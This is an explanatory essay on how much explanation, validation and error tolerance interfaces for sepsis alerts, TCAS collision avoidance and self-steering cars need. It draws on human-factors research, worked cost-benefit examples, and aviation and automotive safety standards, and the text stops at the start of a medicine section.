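# Matching explanation, validation and error tolerance to risk in medical, aviation and driving interfaces

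## Stakes, explanation, validation and attention in three settings

A safety-critical interface is the part of a machine that people use to monitor, direct or override it in work where a failure can kill, injure or do serious damage. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) lists healthcare, aviation and transportation among the safety-critical industries, along with energy, construction and space. In these fields, automation often advises or acts while a human stays in charge, so designers have to decide how much the system explains, how thoroughly to test it, and what happens when the system or its user makes a mistake.

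Reading an explanation takes the user's time and attention at the moment of use, whereas the maker tests the product before anyone relies on it. It is therefore an open question whether greater danger is a reason to explain more, or to test more and give the user less to read.

A doctor on a hospital ward sees that a patient's sepsis score has just crossed a threshold. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The software estimates its likelihood from the temperature, heart rate and blood tests in the patient's record. The doctor must decide whether to examine the patient, order more tests or start antibiotics. The 2021 guidelines of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international group of intensive-care societies, recommend antibiotics within an hour if the patient may be in shock or very probably has sepsis, and allow up to three hours if sepsis is only possible.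 The doctor therefore has time to open the chart and check what raised the score, though other patients are also waiting.

A flight crew has far less time. In July 2025, Southwest Airlines flight 1496 was climbing out of Burbank, California, when its collision-avoidance system issued two alerts that required the pilots to climb and then descend (Fortune, 2025). The jet dropped 625 feet, and the manoeuvre injured crew members. The other aircraft came no closer than 4.86 miles laterally and 350 feet vertically, according to Insurance Journal's *Southwest Crew Members Injured After Jet Makes Evasive Move Over California* (2025).

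Airliners carry TCAS II for this purpose. It divides the distance to another aircraft by the closing speed to estimate the seconds left before the two are closest. At flight 1496's height, the thresholds are 45 seconds for a "traffic advisory", which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft, and 30 seconds for a "resolution advisory", which instructs them to climb, descend or level off. The logic assumes that the pilot starts to respond to a first command within five seconds. In its guidance *Air Carrier Operational Approval and Use of TCAS II* (2013), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, directs pilots to respond at once unless doing so would endanger the flight or they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) adds that the duty applies even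 when the command contradicts air traffic control.

A driver is on a motorway in a car that steers itself and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but she must supervise it throughout. At 110 kilometres an hour, she covers about 30 metres every second. If the lane markings disappear, the car may sound a takeover request, which signals that she must resume control. It may also drift without any signal because the software has not detected its mistake. Engineers call this a silent failure, and the driver can catch it only by watching the road.

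| | Clinician, sepsis score | Flight crew, collision command | Driver, self-steering car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Death or organ damage for one patient | Loss of two aircraft and everyone aboard | Death or injury in one or more vehicles, or on foot |
| Time available | Minutes to a few hours | 15 to 35 seconds to closest approach, depending on altitude; about 5 to begin responding | Often a few seconds, sometimes with no warning |
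| Reversibility | Partial: a doctor can stop a drug but cannot recover lost hours | None after a collision; a needless climb costs some height and perhaps an injury | None after a crash; before it, braking or steering may still suffice |
| User training | Years of medicine, often little on the particular score | Formal instruction and testing on this system, with regular refreshers | A driving licence, usually nothing on this system |
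| Who bears the harm | The patient | The crew, their passengers and the other aircraft | The driver, passengers and other road users |

These rows make up a task's risk profile, which covers the likelihood, severity and reversibility of the harm, and the time pressure. Regulators compress some of this into formal risk grades. The rows do not all increase together. The flight crew face the worst outcome and get the shortest message, but they are also the best prepared. The FAA guidance sets a pass mark of 90 percent on knowledge of the system and calls for crews to practise every type of resolution advisory at least once every 36 months. The driver has about as little time as the crew and almost none of their training. Only the doctor has time to read, and only she is not physically at risk.

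Acting on an alert also carries a risk. KQED (2025), a San Francisco broadcaster, reported the official finding that the pilots' sudden climb to avoid another aircraft injured four people on a United Airlines flight in September 2024. Designers who consider only the harm from missed dangers will build interfaces that raise the alarm too readily.

### What the designer can vary

Transparency means showing the user what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Explanation depth is how much the interface tells the user beyond its bare output. A sepsis score of 78 out of 100, shown alone, has almost no depth. Naming falling blood pressure as the main contributor adds some, and a forecast for the next six hours with a margin of error adds much more. The collision-avoidance command has little depth. A voice tells the crew to climb, and the vertical-speed display marks the rates to avoid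 in red and the rate to fly in green, but neither gives a reason. Any preparation comes earlier, from training and usually from the traffic advisory some seconds before.

In *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a survey of how automated systems explain themselves to the people who work with them, Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024) distinguish between a model's explainability, the explanations it yields, and the interface that fits those explanations to a job. An algorithm that specialists can analyze may still give a nurse nothing useful. They also match explanations to users' expertise, with simplified explanations for lay users and in-depth, sector-specific information for trained operators such as pilots. In-depth information seems right for planning a flight or reviewing one afterwards, but it fails during a collision alert because even an expert pilot has no extra time to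 read it. One compromise in the survey is a working display with explanatory features on demand. This is an example of what designers call progressive disclosure, in which the display shows the essential item first and further detail only on request.

Explaining one output differs from disclosing a system's general limits, though people often call both "transparency". "The score rose because blood pressure fell" explains one patient's result, whereas "The score misses some cases, and more of them in patients already on antibiotics" would describe a limit of the tool, which a doctor could learn once, when not busy. TCAS also has general limits, which pilots learn on the ground. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder (the radio unit that answers its signals), and it depends on the altitude that the other aircraft reports. The distinction matters for attention because users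 must attend to an explanation each time it appears, but learning a general limit takes attention mostly at the start. It also matters for safety because a clear and accurate account of how a system reached an answer does not show how often such answers are wrong. Kong and colleagues therefore want interfaces that let people recognise a system's functional limitations as well as interpret its decisions.

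Validation is evidence, from before and after release, that a system and its interface are safe enough for their intended use. For TCAS, for example, developers ran millions of computer simulations. In 1982, Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours of scheduled service with the displays hidden from the pilots, to test when alerts occurred. In 1987, it flew an improved version for about 1,200 hours with the displays visible, to test how pilots used them. Safety studies then estimated that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, although it would also cause a few.

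That estimate also assumed that pilots would respond as expected. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) checked this for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, using a year of radar recordings and 1,176 resolution advisories. In the worst cases, pilots followed only a third correctly. Airbus's summary of the study for its customers reports that crews followed 33.7 percent of "climb" and "descend" commands correctly, fell short of the target in 44.2 percent and flew 22.1 percent wrongly.

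Some of the shortfall may come from the scoring. Under the stricter method, scoring begins at eight seconds, but a pilot in level flight who reacts in the expected five seconds and then accelerates at the expected rate for 3.1 seconds reaches the required descent rate at 8.1 seconds. Timing cannot account for all of the shortfall, though, because pilots often failed to follow climb and descend commands correctly even when the advisory lasted longer. The definition of validation should include the interface because testing the device with an idealised pilot leaves part of the system untested.

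Error tolerance is the ability of a system to keep a machine's or a user's mistake from causing harm. In 2023 a controller at Burbank gave two passenger jets directions that brought them too close together. TCAS alerted both crews, both complied, and the aircraft came no closer than about 1,700 feet, according to *Events occurred in New York City and Burbank, California*, a notice from the NTSB, the US accident investigator. A separate system and two trained crews kept the controller's mistake from going further. Rewording a message can also help. Some pilots responded to the spoken command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" by manoeuvring the wrong way, so the designers replaced it with "Level off, level off", which explains no more but is harder to misinterpret.

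### Why attention runs out

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and working memory that a task takes up. Working memory holds what a person is thinking about. In an influential 2001 review, the psychologist Nelson Cowan put its capacity at about four items. An item fades within seconds unless the person keeps it in mind. Practice changes what counts as an item, so "climb" is one familiar manoeuvre to a trained pilot but several separate steps to a novice. A reason shown next to a command may add two or three items to a working memory that is already full.

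How much two tasks interfere depends on which tasks they are as well as on the total load. According to the multiple resource theory of Christopher Wickens, an engineering psychologist, two tasks interfere more when they use the same sense, the same kind of mental code (words or spatial layout) or the same stage of processing (perceiving and deciding, or carrying out a response). A driver can usually listen to directions while steering, but she has to take her eyes off the road to read them. A spoken explanation frees the eyes but still uses language, so it will compete with a conversation or, in a cockpit, with the radio. The driver or pilot also still has to judge whether the explanation is any good.

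People who run short of attention take shortcuts. Bach and colleagues note that quick judgement serves experienced people well in simple, familiar situations, but they also link limited attention to over-reliance, in which users accept a system's suggestions even when these are wrong. Following automated advice without checking it enough is usually called automation bias. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. An explanation can support this only if the user has enough attention left to check it, and a formula can express the trade-off between the time spent and the errors prevented. Low workload causes a different problem, because a driver with nothing to do for an hour has plenty of capacity but may not be paying attention when the car drifts.

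She then lacks situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around her, understanding it, and foreseeing what will happen next. She might see a lorry, grasp that it is slowing, and expect to reach it in four seconds. An interface can help with any one of these steps without helping with the others. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, found this three-level definition in all 14 of the systematic reviews they examined. They also report that the concept is contested. One critic calls it just a label for various mental activities, and others think the levels separate processes that run together in practice.

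### Measuring workload and awareness

The most common workload measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that asks people after a task to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. It is cheap and works nearly anywhere. But as *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* points out, a rating given afterwards cannot capture changes from moment to moment, and a ten-second overload in a quiet half-hour may barely affect the rating.

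Secondary tasks measure attention during the main task. The experimenter adds a small job, such as pressing a button at each tone, and treats slower or missed responses as a sign that the main task has used up the person's attention. The extra job also adds load, so it may disturb the attention it is meant to measure. Eye trackers avoid this by recording where people look and for how long, but a pilot can look straight at a dial and not take it in. Moens and colleagues conclude that gaze captures only perception, the first level of situation awareness, and that workload, emotion and the task also affect gaze.

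Researchers mostly measure overall situation awareness with one of two instruments. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments and ask participants what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. They then compare the answers with those of experts who have full knowledge of the situation. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants rate after the task how well they understood the situation, how much of their attention it demanded and how much attention they had to give.

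Most of the studies that Moens and colleagues cover found no significant correlation between the two. One reason is that people cannot report what they failed to notice, so a driver who missed the lorry may rate her awareness as high. Self-ratings also reflect people's confidence and their results, since those who did well tend to assume that they knew what was going on.

Another reason is that workload is built into the SART score, which is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply of attention. *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior* tested inexperienced pilots in a simulator and found that their mean SART score fell from 21.5 to 18.0 when they had to do a second task while flying. Demand rose from 6.30 to 10.73 and supply from 17.69 to 19.28, which together account for about 2.8 of the 3.5 points lost. Rated understanding did not change significantly. Someone who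 read only the total would conclude that the pilots had lost track of the situation, but they mostly reported being busier.

SAGAT has the better record. In the reviews that Moens and colleagues summarise, it detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 that used it as intended. However, Mica Endsley, who devised SAGAT, also carried out that analysis, and its results are valid only if the expected differences existed. There is little evidence on the reliability of the scores. Reviews also reach different conclusions about whether the freezes disturb performance, and *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* notes that the interruptions make the method hard to use in real traffic. Still, if an explanation raises SART scores but does not change SAGAT scores, users probably feel better informed without knowing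 more. This problem extends well beyond these two instruments, because Bach and colleagues found that studies of people working with AI in safety-critical industries mostly measure perceptions, trust and attitudes.

Different kinds of evidence suit different questions. Theory predicts which tasks will interfere with each other, but seldom how much they will do so in a real cockpit or ward. Rules show what a regulator requires, but not that it works. A laboratory experiment can isolate the effect of one display, usually with volunteers who face no consequences for mistakes. Simulators add realistic tasks and trained people, although participants know that no one will die. Experiments with clinicians test real expertise, often on written cases and without a ward's interruptions. Records of systems in use show what people did when the risks were real, but rarely why. The EUROCONTROL radar data,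 for example, contain each aircraft's climb or descent but not the pilot's reasons. Accident investigations can reconstruct those reasons in detail, but only for cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often the same interface worked.

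## When an explanation is worth the time it takes

Two opposite rules for high-stakes interfaces both sound sensible. Under the first, a system explains more when the possible harm is worse. Under the second, when a dangerous task is also urgent, the system explains less and its makers test it more.

An explanation can help a user catch an error in a particular case, which overall test results cannot do. Suppose that a program recommends drug doses and got 97 percent of its test cases right. A doctor cannot tell from that figure whether the program is wrong about her patient, who may have a condition that none of the test patients had. An explanation might reveal the error, for instance by showing that the program relied on a kidney reading from before the patient's kidneys began to fail. Catching that mistake matters more when the drug is more dangerous. The doctor may also have to justify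 the dose later, to the family or in court, and saying that the program is usually right is a weak justification. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, a framework for designing explanations of AI systems, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) similarly consider explanations of single predictions crucial where someone must justify a specific decision, such as a diagnosis or a loan.

But they also divide explanations by reader. Developers need technical detail to find faults, and auditors need a structured account they can compare with regulations. Doctors and others who use the output in real time need an explanation they can quickly understand and act on. So a dangerous system may need a very deep explanation for developers or auditors, but not on the doctor's screen during a shift.

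The case for explaining less goes back at least to the Space Shuttle. Engineers at NASA's Mission Control monitored the Shuttle's thrusters on screens crowded with pressures, temperatures and voltages. If an engine developed a fault during a burn, they had to decide quickly whether to continue. Continuing could destroy the engine or the Shuttle, while stopping early could force the orbiter to ditch in the ocean. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013; first appeared in 1995) describes ways for software to select how much to show these engineers. The computer already has the data and can easily display them, but people need time to review them and may get confused if they hurry.

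Their method puts a value on each extra item of information. The software first estimates how likely each fault is, using all the data it has. It then works out which action looks best given only the data on the screen, and which looks best with the extra item added. It compares these two actions using the full data. If the action stays the same, the item is worth nothing. The net value also accounts for delay, because the expected outcomes get worse while the engineer reads.

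Suppose the pressure in a fuel tank seems to fall during a burn. The engineer would stop the engine on that reading alone. A trend line showing the sensor oscillating as broken sensors typically do would change her decision, so the display should include it. The display can omit the temperature of a healthy tank on the other side, because it wouldn't affect her decision. Horvitz and Barry's earlier software used simpler rules with a similar aim. When a fault became likely, the panel for the affected engine expanded while the panels kept their overall arrangement, and engineers could still call up anything by hand. They judged that this worked well.

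This supports showing less, but testing more needs a separate argument. If a flight crew have no time to check a command to climb, something other than their own checking has to protect them from a wrong command, such as design, testing or training. TCAS is easier to test in simulation because its task involves only a few quantities. Motorway traffic is far more varied, so a test programme is more likely to miss the situation that later causes a crash. The two rules therefore conflict most sharply in driving, where the user has little time to check the system and the developers have the most trouble testing it. A doctor with ten minutes can usually have both a well-tested tool and an explanation.

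### Three levels of transparency

A designer needs to know what information an interface could show before deciding how much of it to show. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, sorts this information into three levels, which form the SAT model. The report focuses on people who supervise robots and unmanned vehicles, but the levels apply to other automation too.

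Level 1 covers the system's goals, current actions and proposed next steps. Level 2 covers the reasons for them, including the constraints that shaped the plan. Level 3 covers what the system predicts will happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain the prediction is. In a self-steering car, "steering will switch off" is level 1, "the lane markings have disappeared" is level 2, and "the car will leave its lane in four seconds" is level 3.

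The SAT model's structure is based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. In Endsley's account, each level builds on the one below, since people cannot foresee what they have not understood, but the SAT levels are different kinds of information, and a designer can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggest that in a time-sensitive situation an operator may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, without the reasoning. That seems right for the car, since a driver with four seconds to respond gains more from knowing how much time she has than from learning about the lane markings.

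Sometimes she does need the reasoning, though. In one of their examples, planning software sends a distant vehicle to a target instead of the nearest one. This looks like a mistake unless the operator knows that the nearest vehicle lacks the right equipment. Level 2 information like this can be shown graphically. The suggested display uses the opacity of each vehicle's icon to show how well it fits the mission, so the operator can see the reason at a glance.

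Chen and colleagues hope that transparency will lead to appropriate reliance. They do not expect it to make people trust a system more, and they want trust to fall if the display reveals that the system is unreliable.

The model does not settle how much information to show at each level, when to show it, or what to remove first when time runs short. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information, and they proposed to limit this by having the software do calculations for the operator and by combining related information in one graphic. They left the measurement of workload and the writing of design guidelines to later research. (In later simulation experiments, Chen, Barnes and colleagues reported that operators performed better as the systems became more transparent.)

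Their own review already included evidence that more information doesn't always help. In a study of automated air traffic control, a graphic showing the uncertainty in the environment helped people judge, but adding projected flight paths did not significantly improve accuracy. Putting more information into less space can also make it harder to read. Chen and colleagues describe an icon that combines five kinds of evidence about trust in one symbol, and they object that it has too many combinations to remember and that two of them can look almost the same. Such an icon saves reading time only for people who have already learned it, which a trained pilot might do but most car owners won't.

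### A rough calculation

The formula below illustrates what the amount of explanation should depend on. It is much simpler than Horvitz and Barry's related measure, and all of its numbers are invented.

Take the doctor with the dosing program again, and suppose that she could read an explanation before accepting a dose. Reading it is worthwhile on average if

p·d·H > c·t + (1 − p)·r·K

The left side is the benefit. The dose is wrong with probability p, the explanation raises her chance of noticing by d, and H is the harm she avoids by noticing. The right side is the loss. Reading takes t seconds, and c is the loss per second. The last term covers the risk that the explanation puts her off good advice. The dose is right with probability 1 − p, the explanation raises her chance of rejecting it anyway by r, and K is the harm from that mistake.

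Chen and colleagues list the same four possibilities in a table, with the user accepting or overriding advice that is right or wrong. They add a fifth, in which the user rightly overrides wrong advice but replaces it with another wrong answer. So d in the formula should include only the errors the doctor can correct.

Suppose the program is wrong in one case out of ten (p = 0.10), a wrong dose does 100 units of harm, and the explanation adds 0.3 to her chance of noticing the error. The expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.3 × 100 = 3.0 units. Reading takes 60 seconds at a loss of 0.01 units per second, or 0.6 units. If the explanation also adds 0.05 to her chance of rejecting a good dose, and each such rejection loses 10 units, the expected loss from those rejections is 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 units. The total expected loss is 1.05 units, which is less than the benefit, so she should read the explanation.

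| Case | Benefit | Cost | Worth reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program wrong in 10% of cases | 3.0 | 1.05 | Yes |
| Program wrong in 1% of cases | 0.3 | about 1.1 | No |
| Wrong in 1% of cases, with ten times the harm | 3.0 | about 1.1 | Yes |
| Wrong in 10% of cases, with each second costing five times as much | 3.0 | 3.45 | No |

If the other values stay the same, the explanation stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below about 3.6 percent. The third row shows that greater harm justifies more reading if nothing else changes. Usually, though, other values change too. In an emergency, each second of delay does more harm, and the makers of a dangerous product have often worked harder to reduce its errors. If the harm rises tenfold and the error rate falls tenfold, the benefit of the explanation stays the same.

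With the same numbers, improving the program reduces the total harm more than explaining its output does. If the doctor never notices a wrong dose without an explanation, a 10 percent error rate gives an expected harm of 10 units per use. The explanation reduces this to 7, but its drawbacks add 1.05, for a total of about 8. Cutting the error rate to 1 percent without an explanation reduces the total to 1. Adding the explanation to the improved program raises the total to about 1.8.

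That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of testing. Testing reveals errors, but the error rate falls only if the developers fix what they find or keep the program off the market. A low error rate is also hard to demonstrate. A developer needs about 300 representative cases without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. If developers cannot lower the rate, or cannot show that they have, the explanation may be the best protection available.

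### Deadlines and other ways the formula fails

The formula gives every second the same weight, which is wrong when there is a deadline. People read silently at roughly four words a second, so a twenty-word reason would use up the whole five seconds a pilot has to start responding to a collision-avoidance command. The doctor's one-minute explanation would take twelve times as long as the pilot has.

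Reading an explanation does much more harm if it makes the user miss the deadline for acting. Suppose that acting too late on correct advice does as much harm as following wrong advice, 100 units. If the advice is right nine times out of ten, a user who always reads past the deadline loses 90 units on average to gain at most 3. Reading only part of the explanation may not help, because it can create a doubt that the user has no time to resolve. So the designer must first check that the user has time to both read and act. If not, the explanation belongs in training or in a review afterwards.

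An explanation can also do harm by making bad advice persuasive. Then d is negative, because the user would have been more likely to notice the error without the explanation. Simkute (2024) warns in a doctoral thesis, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (University of Edinburgh), that explanations can lead experts to rely on a system too much. If d were −0.1 in the first example, the explanation would do 1 unit of harm per use even if reading it took no time.

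A program with an average error rate of 1 percent is probably wrong more often with some kinds of patient than with others. Suppose one case in ten is difficult and has an 8 percent error rate, while the rest have a rate of about 0.2 percent. Explaining every case would waste time, but explaining the difficult ones would bring a benefit of 2.4 at a cost of about 1.06. This is a good reason to show uncertainty, so that the doctor knows when to read the explanation. However, this works only if the program can recognise its difficult cases, and it doesn't help with silent failures.

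Reading explanations can also build skill, which the formula leaves out because it covers only the decision at hand. Simkute argues that experts who mostly accept or reject a system's output get less practice at gathering and weighing evidence themselves, so their skills may fade and newcomers may never acquire them. Suppose a trainee reads explanations for 50 cases in the second row of the table, where the formula gives a loss of about 0.8 units per reading. She loses about 40 units in total. If the reading permanently adds 0.1 to her chance of noticing a wrong dose, she gains 0.1 units per case, or 100 units over her next thousand cases, which more than makes up for the loss.

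Explanations may not teach this well. Simkute also reports that experts tend to skip explanations that seem irrelevant, or accept them out of habit. If the purpose is learning, a trainee can often learn from past cases, when no patient is waiting.

### When most alerts are false

An alert is also a kind of advice, and it can be wrong far more often than its accuracy figures seem to imply. Suppose a tool monitors 10,000 patients, 2 percent of whom have sepsis. It flags 80 percent of the patients who have sepsis (its sensitivity) and raises no alert for 90 percent of those who do not (its specificity).

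The tool flags 160 of the 200 patients with sepsis and 980 of the 9,800 without it. Only 160 of the 1,140 alerts are true, or about 14 percent, a share called the positive predictive value. It is so low because there are 49 patients without sepsis for every patient who has it, so even a small error rate among patients without sepsis produces many false alerts.

If specificity were 99 percent, there would be 98 false alerts instead of 980, and about 62 percent of alerts would be true. Perfect sensitivity, with specificity still at 90 percent, would raise the share of true alerts only to about 17 percent. That share also depends on how common sepsis is. On a ward where 20 percent of patients have sepsis, about two-thirds of the original tool's alerts would be true. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the share of true alerts found in an intensive care unit will be the same on its general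 wards.

Raising specificity usually means missing more patients, because the easy way to do it is to require a higher score before the tool raises an alert. If the change to 99 percent specificity cut sensitivity to 50 percent, about half of the alerts would be true, but the tool would miss 100 patients with sepsis instead of 40. Improving both figures at once takes better data or a better model.

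An explanation may help a nurse dismiss a false alert, but it does not reduce the number of alerts. If each alert came with an explanation that took a minute to read, the original tool would require 19 hours of reading, including more than 16 hours on patients without sepsis. At 99 percent specificity and the original sensitivity, the total would be 4.3 hours. Chen and colleagues name a high rate of false alarms as the most likely reason people stop trusting and using automation. Researchers use the term "alert fatigue" for a decline in response after many false or unimportant alerts, and hospital records show how often clinicians override alerts.

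An explanation may not be worthwhile even when a high share of alerts are false. With the dosing program, following wrong advice was the more harmful mistake. With a sepsis alert, following wrong advice may lead to an unnecessary examination, but rejecting a correct alert may lead to a death. Suppose these harms are 2 and 100 units and the other values stay the same. If 14 percent of alerts are true, the explanation saves about 0.5 units of unnecessary work, but it takes 0.6 units of reading time and adds 0.7 units of harm because it leads staff to reject a few true alerts.

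The result reverses if the explanation makes staff less likely to reject true alerts. A nurse who has dismissed six false alarms may take the seventh alert seriously because the screen shows a sharp fall in blood pressure. The 0.7 then becomes a benefit, and the total benefit of about 1.2 exceeds the 0.6 lost to reading. So a designer most needs to know how the explanation changes the response to true alerts, which a test of only how quickly staff dismiss false alarms does not measure.

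### Adjusting explanation to the user and the situation

So far, we have assumed that a minute of reading burdens the user equally whether it is spent on the first explanation of the day or the fiftieth. Margondai and Mouloua (2026) drop that assumption in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*. The paradox is that the same explanation helps in some contexts and harms in others. They propose that explanations prompt people to question their own judgement, which uses up working memory and weakens their sense of control. If this goes on long enough, people give up on the system, even if its explanations are correct.

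They express this mathematically by treating the sense of control as a quantity that drifts up or down over time with random fluctuations, much as financial models treat share prices. The drift depends on the level of information, I, on a scale from 0 to 5:

drift = 0.10 − 0.05·I − 0.01·I²

A user's sense of control drifts upward at low levels of information and downward above a level of about 1.5. At level 4 the drift is −0.26 per time unit, assuming a time unit of about ten minutes. A user with average working memory gives up when her sense of control has halved, which takes about 25 minutes at this level. Each additional item of working memory capacity adds seven or eight minutes.

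Margondai and Mouloua then calculate the best policy, which is to give information while the user feels in control and has not yet received much, and to withhold it once the user is depleted. In their simulations, this policy produces an average decision quality of 7.8, compared with 6.4 for constant maximum information and 4.1 for none. However, 47 percent of simulated users eventually give up under it, compared with 10 percent of those who receive no information.

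These figures all come from simulations, not from observing people. Margondai and Mouloua took some parameter values from published research and chose others to reproduce the expected pattern. They report that simulations "validated" five predictions, meaning that simulated users who followed the equations behaved as the equations imply. Their main result, that a moderate amount of information is best, was also partly an assumption, because they designed their formula for decision quality to rise and then fall as information increases. With the values they publish, that formula peaks at an information level of about 3.5, but their results table puts the peak at 2. They say that experiments with people are under way.

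The theory still offers a testable idea: designers should budget explanations over a whole shift instead of judging each one separately. Its advice about urgency needs more caution. Margondai and Mouloua recommend giving more information as a deadline approaches, but their deadline is the end of a 100-minute session, and in their equations reading never delays the user's action. The advice may suit an analyst finishing a report, but it offers little guidance for a pilot with five seconds to act, so it need not contradict the case for explaining less in an emergency.

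Simkute asks how explanations should vary with the user's expertise, the risk and the time pressure. The thesis combines high and low levels of each into eight situations and suggests design goals for them. When the risk is high, the interface should slow experts down, for example by requiring an extra action before they can proceed, so that they do not rely on intuition alone. When time is short, the interface should show less, present one item at a time and make the critical information easy to see.

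Simkute derived this framework from earlier research on how experts decide. That research found that experts under time pressure do better with less information and fewer options, but that people tend to use every source available to them, even when they are already overloaded. Hurried users may therefore open optional detail even when they would do better without it. This weakens the usual defence of progressive disclosure, which is that optional detail doesn't burden people who don't want it.

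The thesis includes workshops and interviews, but neither tested whether the framework improves decisions. In the workshops, 32 interface designers at the BBC and seven design students suggested ways to meet the framework's goals, such as colour codes for risk, checklists and enforced delays. Nobody measured whether these suggestions reduced users' mistakes. One of the scientists Simkute interviewed about their software preferred to check results by eye, because this was quick and easier to interpret than the program's validation feature. An explanation adds less when users can inspect the result directly and quickly.

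The framework's recommendations conflict when a task is both risky and urgent, because it calls for slowing the user down and for helping her act fast. In one of Simkute's invented scenarios, a journalist has minutes to choose a photograph of three political leaders for a breaking story, and the software's top suggestion shows the wrong man. An extra confirmation step would make sense there, since it takes only a few seconds and might prevent an embarrassing error. The same step before a collision command would use up most of the time the pilot has to respond. Designers who use the framework should therefore first establish how much time the user has, and then consider the risk. An enforced pause deliberately increases t in the hope of raising d, and greater severity can justify it only while the user can still act in time.

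## How risk grades set the amount of validation

In the dosing example, making the program more accurate prevented more harm than explaining its output. Regulators and standards bodies use risk grades to set how accurate a product must be before anyone relies on it, and how its maker must prove that accuracy. Engineers list the ways a function can fail, grade each failure mainly by the harm it could do, and look up the evidence required for that grade. A worse grade requires more analysis, testing and independent checking, but seldom a longer explanation for the user, although the grade often depends on an assumption about what the user will do.

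### Aviation

The American rule 14 CFR 25.1309 and its European counterpart, CS 25.1309, govern the systems of large airliners. Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they ask what would happen if each function, such as showing the pilots whether the wings are level, stopped working or gave false information. They place each answer, called a "failure condition", in a category.

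| Failure condition | Typical effect | Probability limit per flight hour | Software level and number of objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | No calculation needed | D, 26 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C, 62 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million | B, 69 |
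| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A, 71 |

The limit of one in a billion is partly a convention. According to the European guidance, airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. Rule-makers wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed about one such accident from system failures per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided this allowance equally among them. In addition, no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophic condition.

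A probability limit suits a pump because engineers can measure how quickly it wears out. Software fails when it receives an input that its programmers handled wrongly, and engineers can't look up how often that will happen. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, therefore sets objectives for the development work at each level instead of a failure rate. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the brakes arm when the wheels are spinning or the landing gear is compressed, engineers must test each trigger separately. Level A also requires people who did not write the code to do more of the checking.

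ARP4754B, the guide for whole systems, applies the same levels and gives some credit for redundancy. For example, if a catastrophe requires errors in two independently developed systems, both can be at level B.

Suppose an aircraft is turning in cloud while the captain's display shows it flying level. FAA guidance on cockpit displays classifies this error as hazardous if it affects one pilot's display and catastrophic if it affects both. The probability limit for a catastrophic error is a hundred times stricter. The hazardous grade depends on the other pilot's display being right and on somebody comparing the two.

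European guidance explicitly permits such assumptions. It treats the probability of crew error as infeasible to calculate, and allows analysts to set the probability of a correct response to one if the pilots can recognise the problem and the response does not overload them. Boeing relied on assumptions of this kind for the 737 MAX. The EUROCONTROL radar study of how crews respond to collision-avoidance commands is a reason for caution about these assumptions.

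### Driving

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, combines three ratings. Severity runs up to S3, for injuries likely to kill. Exposure describes how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and runs up to E4, for more than 10 percent of driving time. Controllability describes what share of drivers or other road users could avoid the harm. C1 means at least 99 percent, C2 at least 90 percent, and C3 less than 90 percent.

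A table turns the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, and the result depends only on their sum. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower sums need only ordinary quality management.

A fault in the steering computer could turn the wheels towards the next lane at 110 kilometres an hour. A sideways collision at that speed can kill (S3), many cars spend more than a tenth of their time on fast roads (E4), and few drivers could react in time (C3). Together these ratings give ASIL D, which limits dangerous hardware failures to fewer than one per 100 million hours and requires the most demanding software tests. If the team instead judged that 90 percent of drivers would hold the car in its lane, the grade would fall to ASIL C and the limit would allow ten times as many hardware failures. Engineers must grade the car as though it had no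 safety mechanisms, so they cannot use a planned warning to lower the grade, but they do count the driver's ordinary ability to notice and correct.

But a car can leave its lane without any part breaking, for example because the lane markings are too worn for software that is working as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards, along with foreseeable misuse such as a driver who stops watching the road. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. If developers know that worn markings are a problem, they can improve the software or restrict where it operates. Unknown hazards are harder to deal with because developers first have to find them through analysis, simulation and test driving.

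ISO 21448 has no equivalent of the ASIL. The manufacturer sets its own criterion for acceptable risk and a validation target, such as a distance to drive without a dangerous event.

### Medicine

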